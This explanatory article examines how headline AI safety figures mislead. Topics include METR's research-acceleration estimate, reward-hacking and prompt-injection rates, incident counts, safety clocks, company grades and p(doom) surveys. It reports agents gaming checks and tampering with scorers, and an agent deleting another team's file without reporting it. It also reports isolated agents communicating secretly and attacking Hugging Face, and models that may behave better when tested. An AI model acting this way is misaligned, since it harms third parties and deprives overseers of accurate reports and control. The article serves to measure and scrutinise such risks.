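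Even if every employee answered the Slack poll correctly, its figure of 12 would be compatible with a doubled rate of progress. Suppose that half the time in a research project goes into work that AI can speed up, such as writing code, and the other half into waiting for training runs. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast, the whole project takes 54% as long (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12), so it is 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI reduced the first half to no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast. Faster projects also contribute to progress only if they produce something useful, and researchers who can test ideas with little effort will probably test more bad ones. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would have taken a day or two to set up.

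### Redrawing the trend

Whether the slope has changed depends on how one draws the trend lines. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) asked Claude to redraw METR's graph in several ways, because the trend lines seemed to frame the data too strongly. The main alternative to a changed slope is a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models more capable than its Opus family.

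| Reading of the graph | Slope after ÷ slope before |
|---|---|
| One break in October 2025, no jump (METR) | 1.9 |
| Jump at Mythos and a steeper slope from then on, without the Sonnet models | 1.63 |
| Jump at Mythos and a steeper slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| Public models only, jump at Mythos | Arguably about 1 |

Mowshowitz considers the reading in the last row defensible, though he was always sceptical of it. The ten-week delay in the row above allows for the time researchers need to learn to use a new model and to train the next one with its help.

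A one-time jump in an index can look the same for a while as a lasting increase in its rate of growth. Suppose an index normally rises by 15 points a year, and then one model adds an extra 13.5 points. The index gains 28.5 points that year, 1.9 times the normal amount. If it gains 15 points again the next year, the average over the two years is only 1.45 times the old rate. The models released after the jump therefore provide most of the evidence about whether the change will last.

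Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Their high scores made a lasting change look more plausible than a jump alone. However, dprkay suspects that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 are different versions of models that Anthropic released, in which case they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

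The measured rate also depends on which model families are included. When dprkay excluded the Mythos models, the recent slope was 34.8 points a year, based mostly on Opus models, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two trends cannot both continue for long, because Opus models would soon overtake the stronger Mythos models. Opus may have been catching up because Anthropic could now use Mythos to train it.

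The ratio depends as much on the baseline as on the recent trend. If the index now rises by 29 points a year, the ratio is 2.4 with a baseline of 12 points a year, 1.9 with a baseline of 15 and 1.6 with a baseline of 18. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look too large.

There may be no breakpoint. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration across the industry, it included quadratic, power-law and exponential curves. On smooth curves like these, the ratio depends on which periods one compares. If the rate of progress climbs evenly from 10 to 30 points a year over three years, the third year is 1.6 times as fast as the average of the first two and twice as fast as the first, while the last day is three times as fast as the first day. dprkay favours an interpretation somewhere in between, with progress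 at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and about twice the old rate only recently.

### AI or something else

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist raises a more fundamental objection, accepting the break but disputing its cause. The post points out that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such break that year. Their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible in Epoch's ordinary index without any internal data. Each company thus sped up once, and the industry's leading edge is not moving four times as fast as before. Perhaps Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale training of reasoning models, which had given OpenAI its doubling a year earlier.

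An aggregate can accelerate when none of its parts do. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. But each company's own growth rate had been roughly steady, at three- to fourfold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger share of it.

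If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at roughly its new speed. If AI assistance is the cause, its progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve, and other companies that rely on them as heavily should speed up too. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, according to its executive summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. That favours AI as the cause, but one year of data from one company is too little to settle the matter.

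METR's position is closer to nostalgebraist's than it appears from the headlines. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause only later. By October 2026 it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, an estimate it describes as subjective and very uncertain. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times its old level.

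The other candidates are more researchers, more money and more computing power. Economists often model research as production with diminishing returns, in which each further advance takes more effort than the last. In a simple version, the index rises by *k* points whenever a company's accumulated research effort doubles:

$$\text{points per year} = k \times \text{doublings of effort per year}$$

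In this model, steady growth in effort produces a straight line. If effort doubles every year, the slope is *k*, and the company must quadruple its effort every year to raise the slope to 2*k*. Fast hiring at Anthropic is therefore not enough to explain a doubled slope, because hiring must have sped up or the new researchers must be much better than the old ones. METR originally thought a large acceleration unlikely for a similar reason, because it would require a remarkable increase in inputs other than training compute.

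One researcher quoted by METR said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. By dprkay's guess, the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. METR had access to headcounts, but readers have no figures to show whether this growth accelerated. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

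Computing power for running AI agents is harder to classify, because it is both an input that money can buy and how AI contributes. dprkay estimates from a published chart that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use agents most doubled their spending on them in five weeks last summer, and that it reached at least $7,500 a day each at list prices. Growth like this can speed up research for a few more doublings before it becomes unaffordable. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

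METR's estimate could also be too low. The index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and further automation could speed up research again. But the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so the models may have improved less at open-ended work. The policy's threshold refers to overall capabilities, which nobody has measured.

### A common threshold

Other companies define their thresholds differently and often rely on private tests, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has crossed one or whether another company would have had to act on the same evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum that auditors could check and any company could tighten. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the proposal starts from expected harm. Automated AI research has no single path to harm, so the proposal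 uses the rate of progress instead. The procedure is to quantify progress, establish a baseline trend and test whether a new model breaks it.

How large an acceleration should trigger a warning is a separate choice. A threshold of five times the old rate, sustained for three months, would require 15 months of ordinary progress in three. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's models made less than six months of ordinary progress in that time, and even at METR's upper figure of 3 times they would have made nine. This threshold would not have triggered a warning in 2026, but Anthropic's own threshold of 2 was close enough to the estimates for experts to disagree about whether it had been crossed.

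The errors above are unlikely to trigger a high threshold, since no plausible choice of baseline turns 1.9 into 5. A single exceptional model still could if the rule compares only the beginning and end of the three months. A jump worth 12 months of progress, added to three ordinary months, makes 15 months of progress in three, or five times the usual rate. The disadvantage of a high threshold is delay, because a company could make four years of progress at its old rate in a single year without setting off the alarm.

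The baseline must also stay fixed. Suppose the rate of progress doubles every six months, and a regulator compares each quarter with the 12 months before it. The ratio would stay at about 2.2, so a rule with a higher threshold would never be triggered, however fast progress became. Anthropic's policy avoids this by comparing the present with the period before AI contributed much.

### Expected, not observed

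In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November the company amended the prospectus to say it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

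The policy allows this, since it applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. Counting expectations makes sense for a warning sign, because a slope ratio becomes reliable only after several more models have appeared, and by then the company has been moving at the new speed for months. It also lets Anthropic declare the threshold met without settling whether the observed ratio was 1.7, 1.9 or 2. Outsiders can roughly compare an observed ratio with the scores of released models, but they cannot check a forecast about models that do not yet exist. McCandlish had promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and where it stood against the policy.

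## Rates and counts of misbehaviour and harm

The speed of progress shows how quickly a company needs new safeguards, but not how its models behave. The usual headline indicator for behaviour is the share of tests in which a model misbehaved. This rate can fall while harm grows if people use the models more or each case does more damage.

### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of how AI models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. One of these, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks while defeating the task's purpose. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan publishes the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

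*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios set in 11 environments, with each model attempting every variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

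| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are shares of runs. Faisal's article calls them shares of scenarios, but 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of a scenario.

The lowest figures probably rest on very few cases. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single run. The actual number of runs must be somewhat different, because no whole number of cheating runs out of 125 gives 4.1%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so even if the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra were exact, Claude Opus 5.5 could be cheating anywhere from 1.5 to almost 10 times as often. The gap between either model and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to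 be due to sampling error.

### One run, a hundred runs

The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is 3.3 percentage points, or a factor of about five. As with the medical risks earlier, the ratio sounds more alarming than the difference. But people rarely run an agent only once. If an agent cheats with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that it cheats at least once in *n* runs is

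$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cheating in one run | 0.8% | 4.1% | 5.1 |
| At least once in 10 runs | 8% | 34% | 4.4 |
| At least once in 100 runs | 55% | 98% | 1.8 |
| At least once in 1,000 runs | 99.97% | Almost 100% | 1.0 |
| Average number of cases in 1,000 runs | 8 | 41 | 5.1 |

The two models are equally unsuitable for someone who can't tolerate a single case in 1,000 runs, but one makes five times as much work as the other for whoever has to clean up after each case, however many runs there are.

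The formula fails when runs are not independent. Suppose a model always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the other 24, for an average rate of 4%. A user whose 100 jobs are a random mix of all 25 kinds has a 98% chance of seeing at least one case of cheating. A user who runs the same job 100 times will see either 100 cases or none, and the chance of seeing any is 4%. The expected number of cases is four for both users. Clustering of this kind makes both a clean record and a very bad one more likely.

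Agents can also influence one another, in which case even the expected number may be wrong if it is based on a rate measured on one agent at a time. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest.

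### Per attempt or within fifteen attempts

Some of the tracker's figures are already cumulative. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that such attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts were independent and equally strong, the success rates per attempt would be about 0.16% and 17%. The Nvidia model would then be about 110 times as vulnerable per attempt, compared with 41 times within 15 attempts. The two measures are easy to confuse. Faisal writes that attacks on the Nvidia model succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which sounds like 14 successes out of 15.

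The developers also rank differently on the two benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest cheating rates, but Google has the two lowest rates of successful prompt injection.

Public competitions produce a third kind of figure, the total number of successful attacks. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants in a spring 2025 contest attacked 22 AI models 1.8 million times and succeeded about 62,000 times, or in 3.4% of attempts. Every model failed at least once, which was the main point of The Decoder's report. The same results support both a developer's claim that the models resisted more than 96% of attacks and a critic's claim that none of them was secure. The critic's claim matters more if an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

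Success in these contests is very uneven. Newer figures on Gray Swan's tracker list 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance of success, anyone who made 200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever did. Many of the others may have given up early, and some attackers are presumably much better than others. The average rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model would hold up against a skilled attacker.

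### What a measured rate leaves out

A cheating rate depends on how testers detect cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute uses an AI monitor to check the record of each run, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The US standards agency NIST had people check every successful case that its own tool had flagged. This removes false alarms but does not find cases the tool missed, and NIST describes its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model.

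False alarms distort measured rates most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of cheating runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. True rates of 0.8% and 4.1% would appear as 1.6% and 4.2%, so a fivefold difference would look like a 2.6-fold one. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoids much of this problem by planting loopholes in tasks so that a program can reliably detect when a model uses them. But the automatic check covers only the planted loopholes, and a model may find others.

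The choice of tasks can matter even more. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. That figure does not measure how often it cheats on ordinary work. If a model's cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios, replacing a scenario in which it always cheats with one in which it never does lowers the rate by 4 percentage points, more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

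Anthropic warns that its estimates of how often models misbehave come from a search for interesting failures, and that its researchers often tailored the details to the models they were working on. Another model may score better only because nobody found the version of the test that would have made it fail.

A falling rate is also ambiguous. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes them harder to train on, but a model may still recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results mean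 much outside the settings tested.

### Falling rates and rising harm

Even when a measured rate is accurate and applies to ordinary use, the number of cases can rise while the rate falls. Suppose a developer cuts its agents' rate of misbehaviour from 4% to 1%, while use grows tenfold over the same period, from 1 million runs to 10 million. The rate falls by a factor of four, but the number of cases rises by a factor of 2.5, from 40,000 to 100,000. To keep the number constant, the developer would have had to cut the rate to 0.4%.

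Gray Swan's competitions show the same pattern. Between the 2025 contest and the newer figures, the success rate per attempt fell from 3.4% to 2.8%, while the number of successful attacks rose from 62,000 to 157,308, also about 2.5 times as many. Either figure could have been reported as the headline result, but the models and the attackers both changed, so the comparison is not evidence of a trend in safety.

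The rate is the right measure for a customer choosing between two agents, since the customer will use either one about the same amount. People harmed by agents they don't use, and officials who have to deal with the damage, need the total. A larger total does not by itself mean society is worse off, because ten times as much use may bring ten times as much benefit, and in the example the harm per useful job has fallen.

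That conclusion assumes that each case does as much damage as before. An agent that can delete records on a company's servers can do more damage than one that can only edit a document. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports UK AISI's warning that the consequences could grow with capability even if the cheating rate stays constant. More capable models may find ways to cheat that do more harm and are harder to detect, so the measured rate could fall because monitors miss more cases.

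Fogelson and colleagues put this into a formula. If *ε* is the share of test tasks on which a model misbehaves and the harm per case is multiplied by *r* in each unit of time, the expected harm at time *t* is

$$H(t,\varepsilon)=\varepsilon\, r^t$$

The rate *ε* can never exceed 100%, but *H* has no maximum. Suppose the rate halves every year while the harm per case triples:

| Year | Rate of misbehaviour | Harm per case | Expected harm per 100 runs |
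|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2% | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1% | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 27 | 13.5 |

Expected harm per use grows by half every year, even though a chart of the rate would show a large improvement. If use also doubled each year, total expected harm would triple each year. The total grows whenever the yearly growth factors of use, rate and harm per case have a product greater than 1.

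Fogelson and colleagues note that *H* grows without limit if *r* is large enough relative to the growth in effective computing power, which combines spending, better hardware and better methods. As a rough guide to how large, suppose the misbehaviour rate fell as slowly as the error rate does in their model, where halving it takes about 90 times as much effective computing power. If that power grew tenfold a year, the misbehaviour rate would fall by about 30% a year, and expected harm would rise if harm per case grew by more than about 43% a year. Misbehaviour may follow a quite different pattern, since developers also train against it directly.

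Nobody has measured *r*, and the steady exponential growth is an assumption made for illustration. Harm per case could also fall. If the other team in Gray Swan's example had kept a backup, restoring the deleted file would have taken a few minutes. Still, the formula includes harm per case, which a rate leaves out and which a benchmark can't measure if it only marks each run as cheating or honest.

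### Counting reported incidents

Counts of real incidents avoid the artificial setting of a test but have other problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints about AI agents from the software site GitHub, the forums Hacker News and LessWrong, and the social network X. An AI classifier sorts them into 14 categories. The headline total is 3,607, which the project describes as reports, not verified events.

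This total depends on several choices unrelated to how agents behave. It includes only reports that the classifier labelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. It excludes posts from X, because X wants other sites to embed posts instead of copying the text, and records from the AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, because of the database's licence. One report can also belong to several categories, so the published category counts add up to 4,902, which is 36% more than the number of reports.

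Most of the reports are not serious:

| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible (no real damage) | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor (recoverable loss) | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant (real cost to recover) | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe (irreversible or critical harm) | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

A headline could therefore give 3,607 incidents, 739 that were at least significant, or 121 that were severe. A weighted total would come closer to measuring harm, but it would depend on the weights. If a minor incident counts as 1, a significant one as 10 and a severe one as 100, the 121 severe reports make up 62% of the total. If a severe incident counts as 1,000 instead, their share rises to 94%.

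The trend is harder to interpret than the total. The number of reports is a product of three quantities:

$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{cases per use} \times \text{share of cases reported and collected}$$

If use doubles, cases per use halve and the share of cases reported triples, the number of reports triples, even though the number of cases hasn't changed and the agents have become safer. The share reported can rise for many reasons. After a widely covered incident like the attack on Hugging Face, users may post about behaviour they would previously have ignored. A project that searches more sites will also find more complaints. The share can fall if people come to regard small failures as normal.

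The project's monthly chart shows the mix of severities as percentages, so growth in the total number of reports does not distort it directly. But the chart can suggest an improvement even when severe reports are increasing. If severe reports double from 10 a month to 20 while all reports rise from 100 to 500, the severe share falls from 10% to 4%.

The count may miss many cases, as a rough comparison with Gray Swan's figures shows. At a cheating rate of 0.8%, an agent would produce 3,607 cases in about 450,000 runs. Only 217 of the reports are labelled "reward hacking", and the same agent would produce that many in about 27,000 runs. Programmers around the world surely start far more runs than that. Either users notice or report only a tiny share of the cheating, or agents cheat much less in ordinary work than in Gray Swan's scenarios. It is impossible to tell which from the count without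 knowing the number of runs and the share of cheating that users report.

Reports are much better for learning what can go wrong. One well-documented case of an agent deleting a customer's data proves that this can happen, regardless of how many times agents were used, and often shows how to prevent it.

### A hacking score, cut and still rising

Anyone reporting a measure of dangerous capability must choose what to compare it with. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had deliberately weakened the model's hacking skills. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found that hacking material had got into two phases of training and removed it from both, while keeping general programming.

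Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A similar version trained without precautions meant to curb its hacking ability scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said the model did better than its predecessor even with the precautions.

| Measure | Without the precautions | With them | Change |
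|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 90.5% | 81.0% | −9.5 points |
| Failure rate | 9.5% | 19% | Doubled |
| Odds of success | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |

Comparing the two versions shows that removing the data worked, because they differ mainly in the precautions. But the version that scored 90.5% was never released, so the 9.5-point drop doesn't measure a fall in the danger to the public. The comparison with the predecessor is a better guide to that danger, and it shows an increase, because someone who switches from the old model to the new one gets a better hacking tool. The increase would have been larger without the precautions.

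Whether 9.5 points is a large reduction depends on the attacker. An attacker who tries 100 targets once each would break into about 81 instead of 90 or 91. An attack that needs ten successes in a row would work 12% of the time instead of 37%, if the steps are independent and each is as hard as a test task. But an attacker who can make three independent attempts at one target would succeed more than 99% of the time with either version.

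Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that push the absolute frontier of hacking ability. Neither comparison shows whether it succeeded. Finding out would require testing Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same tasks as the strongest models already available to attackers. Because anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, the comparison should also include versions that outsiders have retrained on hacking material. If a little retraining restored most of the missing 9.5 points, 90.5% would be the more relevant score.

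## Single figures for overall danger: clocks, grades, survey probabilities and compute thresholds

Moonshot's score measures only the danger of hacking. Other headline indicators are meant to cover the danger from AI as a whole, and some cover everything that threatens civilisation. Experts express that danger as a time on a clock, a school grade or a probability. Legislators have settled on using the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a proxy for it.

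### Minutes and seconds to midnight

On the Doomsday Clock, midnight stands for a global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945 by veterans of the American atomic bomb project, introduced the clock in 1947. According to a press release from the Bulletin, its Science and Security Board sets the time each year in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the board moved the hands from 89 seconds before midnight to 85, the closest they have ever been.

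The board sets the clock by discussing the state of the world and agreeing on a time. It has no formula for converting events into seconds, so the four-second change doesn't measure a definite amount of danger. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains that the hands move according to whether anyone took steps against the threats. The board's reasons this time included expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) has a separate passage on AI, but nobody can work out how much of the four-second change is due to it.

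The clock is also a bounded measure, since the board is very unlikely to set it to midnight while people are alive to read it. The steps have therefore shrunk as the hands have moved closer to midnight. Mawson (2026), in *‘AI helped push us to 85 seconds to midnight’*, gives the starting point as seven minutes in 1947 and the farthest as 17 minutes in 1991. The 1991 move, from 10 minutes to 17, was 105 times as long as the 2026 move, but few people would conclude that the danger changed 105 times as much.

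Calling the clock the "closest ever" to midnight assumes only that its readings are in the right order, but even that is doubtful over long periods. The clock began as a measure of nuclear danger and now also covers climate change, pandemics and new technologies. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was over before the Bulletin could react. Taken literally, the readings imply that January 2026 was much more dangerous than the week in which nuclear war came closest. Comparisons between neighbouring years are more reliable, because the board and its list of threats change little in that time.

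IMD's *AI Safety Clock* applies the clock image to AI alone. IMD, a business school in Lausanne, defines midnight as the point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence could do significant harm. Its researchers follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and judge how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts, how far it can affect the physical world, and how well regulation is keeping up. They also use expert opinion, but publish no rule for converting this information into minutes to midnight.

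The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. A year later it stood at 20, after a four-minute move that IMD (2025) called its biggest single move. The latest reading, which IMD (2026) announced in March, is 18.

If each minute represented the same amount of risk, the growth of risk would have slowed sharply, from nine minutes in a year to two in six months. Extending the first rate from September 2025 puts midnight in late 2027, and extending the second from March 2026 puts it in September 2030. But IMD did not describe a slowdown. In its March announcement, it called the pace of new models relentless and said that military use of AI had entered a dangerous new phase. Eighteen minutes is about 13 times as long as 85 seconds, but the two clocks cannot be compared because their midnights are different events.

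IMD says its numbers are meant to highlight trends and start discussions, not to make predictions. That is a fair defence of a clock as a way of getting attention, and the list of threats behind a move can be worth reading. IMD has also named some developments that might prompt the next move, such as agents that run continuously across organisations with little human oversight. Unlike the number of minutes on the clock, these developments are something outsiders can check.

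### Letter grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades individual companies rather than the state of the world. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence about nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best.

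The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the scale that American universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' numbers within each domain, then averages the six domains. Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts, but the domains have equal weight, so information sharing, with ten indicators, counts as much as existential safety, with four.

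The institute appears to convert the average back into a letter by giving the highest grade whose value the score reaches. The last column below shows the grades that rounding to the nearest letter would give instead. The earlier scores come from the summer and winter 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026, nearest grade |
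|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | D |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | D− |
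| Mistral | | | 0.33 (F) | F |

Six of the nine grades depend on the rounding rule. Under the other rule, at least one company would score above a C+, and one company would fail instead of three. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 between December and July, but this moved it across the 2.3 cutoff and lowered its grade. The report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

A single letter also hides how uneven a company's record is. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, the domain that concerns control over future systems. Readers who care mainly about openness or about losing control of AI will learn more from the grade for that domain than from the C+. Averaging hides disagreement between reviewers too, since four Cs produce the same average as two As and two Fs. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot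 tell these cases apart.

The index's stated purposes include comparison over time, and most of its indicators stay the same from one edition to the next. Even so, DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then more than halved. Swings that large probably reflect more than the company's conduct. The latest edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer. Anthropic's score has barely moved in a year, but the same reviewers criticised it for weakening its promise to pause development, so a score can stay nearly flat because changes cancel out.

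The evidence is mostly what companies choose to publish, plus a survey that five of the nine answered. The institute admits it has trouble distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice, so a secretive company with good safeguards could score below an open one with mediocre safeguards. xAI's score fell by 44% in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, though the reviewers also criticized its products and testing.

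Mistral, which came last, argues in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add the safety controls their own uses require. This objection has some merit for safeguards that a customer can install, but not for the missing safety framework or whistleblowing policy. Axios also notes that several panel members share strong concerns about advanced AI. Companies' replies to the previous edition did not address the method. The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind and OpenAI describing their own safety work, and an apparently automated message from xAI, "Legacy media lies".

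The index is meant to create reputational pressure, according to the institute's two-page summary. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, citing the growing number that take part. Outsiders cannot confirm that influence, but a company that wants a better grade can at least look up its domain grades and the reviewers' recommendations. The large gaps are also informative, because no plausible rounding rule or set of weights would put Mistral above Anthropic, which did better in all six domains.

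### The probability of catastrophe

Probabilities can avoid the clocks' problem, since 10% is twice as likely as 5%, but only if people mean the same event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that insiders use "p(doom)" for their best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, and that some mean human extinction while others include lesser disasters. It adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

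The largest survey on the subject comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers several times since 2016. In late 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals took part. They answered different versions of the question:

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
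| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effects of advanced AI are extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

One survey thus supports headlines from 5% to 19%. Most of the difference comes from the choice between median and mean. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 52%. The median is 5%, but a few very high answers raise the mean to 16%, much as in the first row. Averaging their log-odds gives about 7%. If the middle person changes from 5% to 10%, the median doubles but the mean rises only to 17%. If the most worried person instead changes from 52% to 92%, the mean rises to 24% and the median stays at 5%.

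Both averages are valid. The median describes a typical respondent, and the mean gives full weight to the few who are very worried. A government that trusts all respondents equally and must choose one probability has a good argument for using the mean, while a newspaper that writes "AI researchers think" is usually better off with the median.

The median answer was twice as high when the question asked about extinction from losing control of AI as when it asked about extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen. Different people answered the two versions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The time limit made little difference, which could mean that respondents expect any catastrophe to happen within a century or that they paid little attention to the dates.

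AI Impacts' *FAQ* draws the opposite lesson from the same figures. Everyone who completed the survey gave an opinion on such outcomes in two ways, and the four versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%, so the group considers the result robust. That is a reasonable reply to the charge that one badly worded question produced the result, but it does not show that the people who answered are typical.

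About 15% of those invited replied. If the other 85% would have given a mean answer of 5%, the mean for everyone invited would be about 7% instead of 16%. If they would have given a mean of 25%, it would be about 24%. The median is even less certain, because most of those invited did not reply and their answers could put it almost anywhere. People who worry about AI may be more eager to answer such a survey, or they may be too busy. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different criticism, that attention to speculative future disasters distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms that AI already causes.

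The choice of group affects the estimate more than the wording of the question does. In February 2026, people attending a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed publication of their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. This median is five times that of the 2023 survey. Many of the attendees had made the subject their career, presumably because they already thought the risk was high, so the difference is not evidence that the danger grew fivefold in two years.

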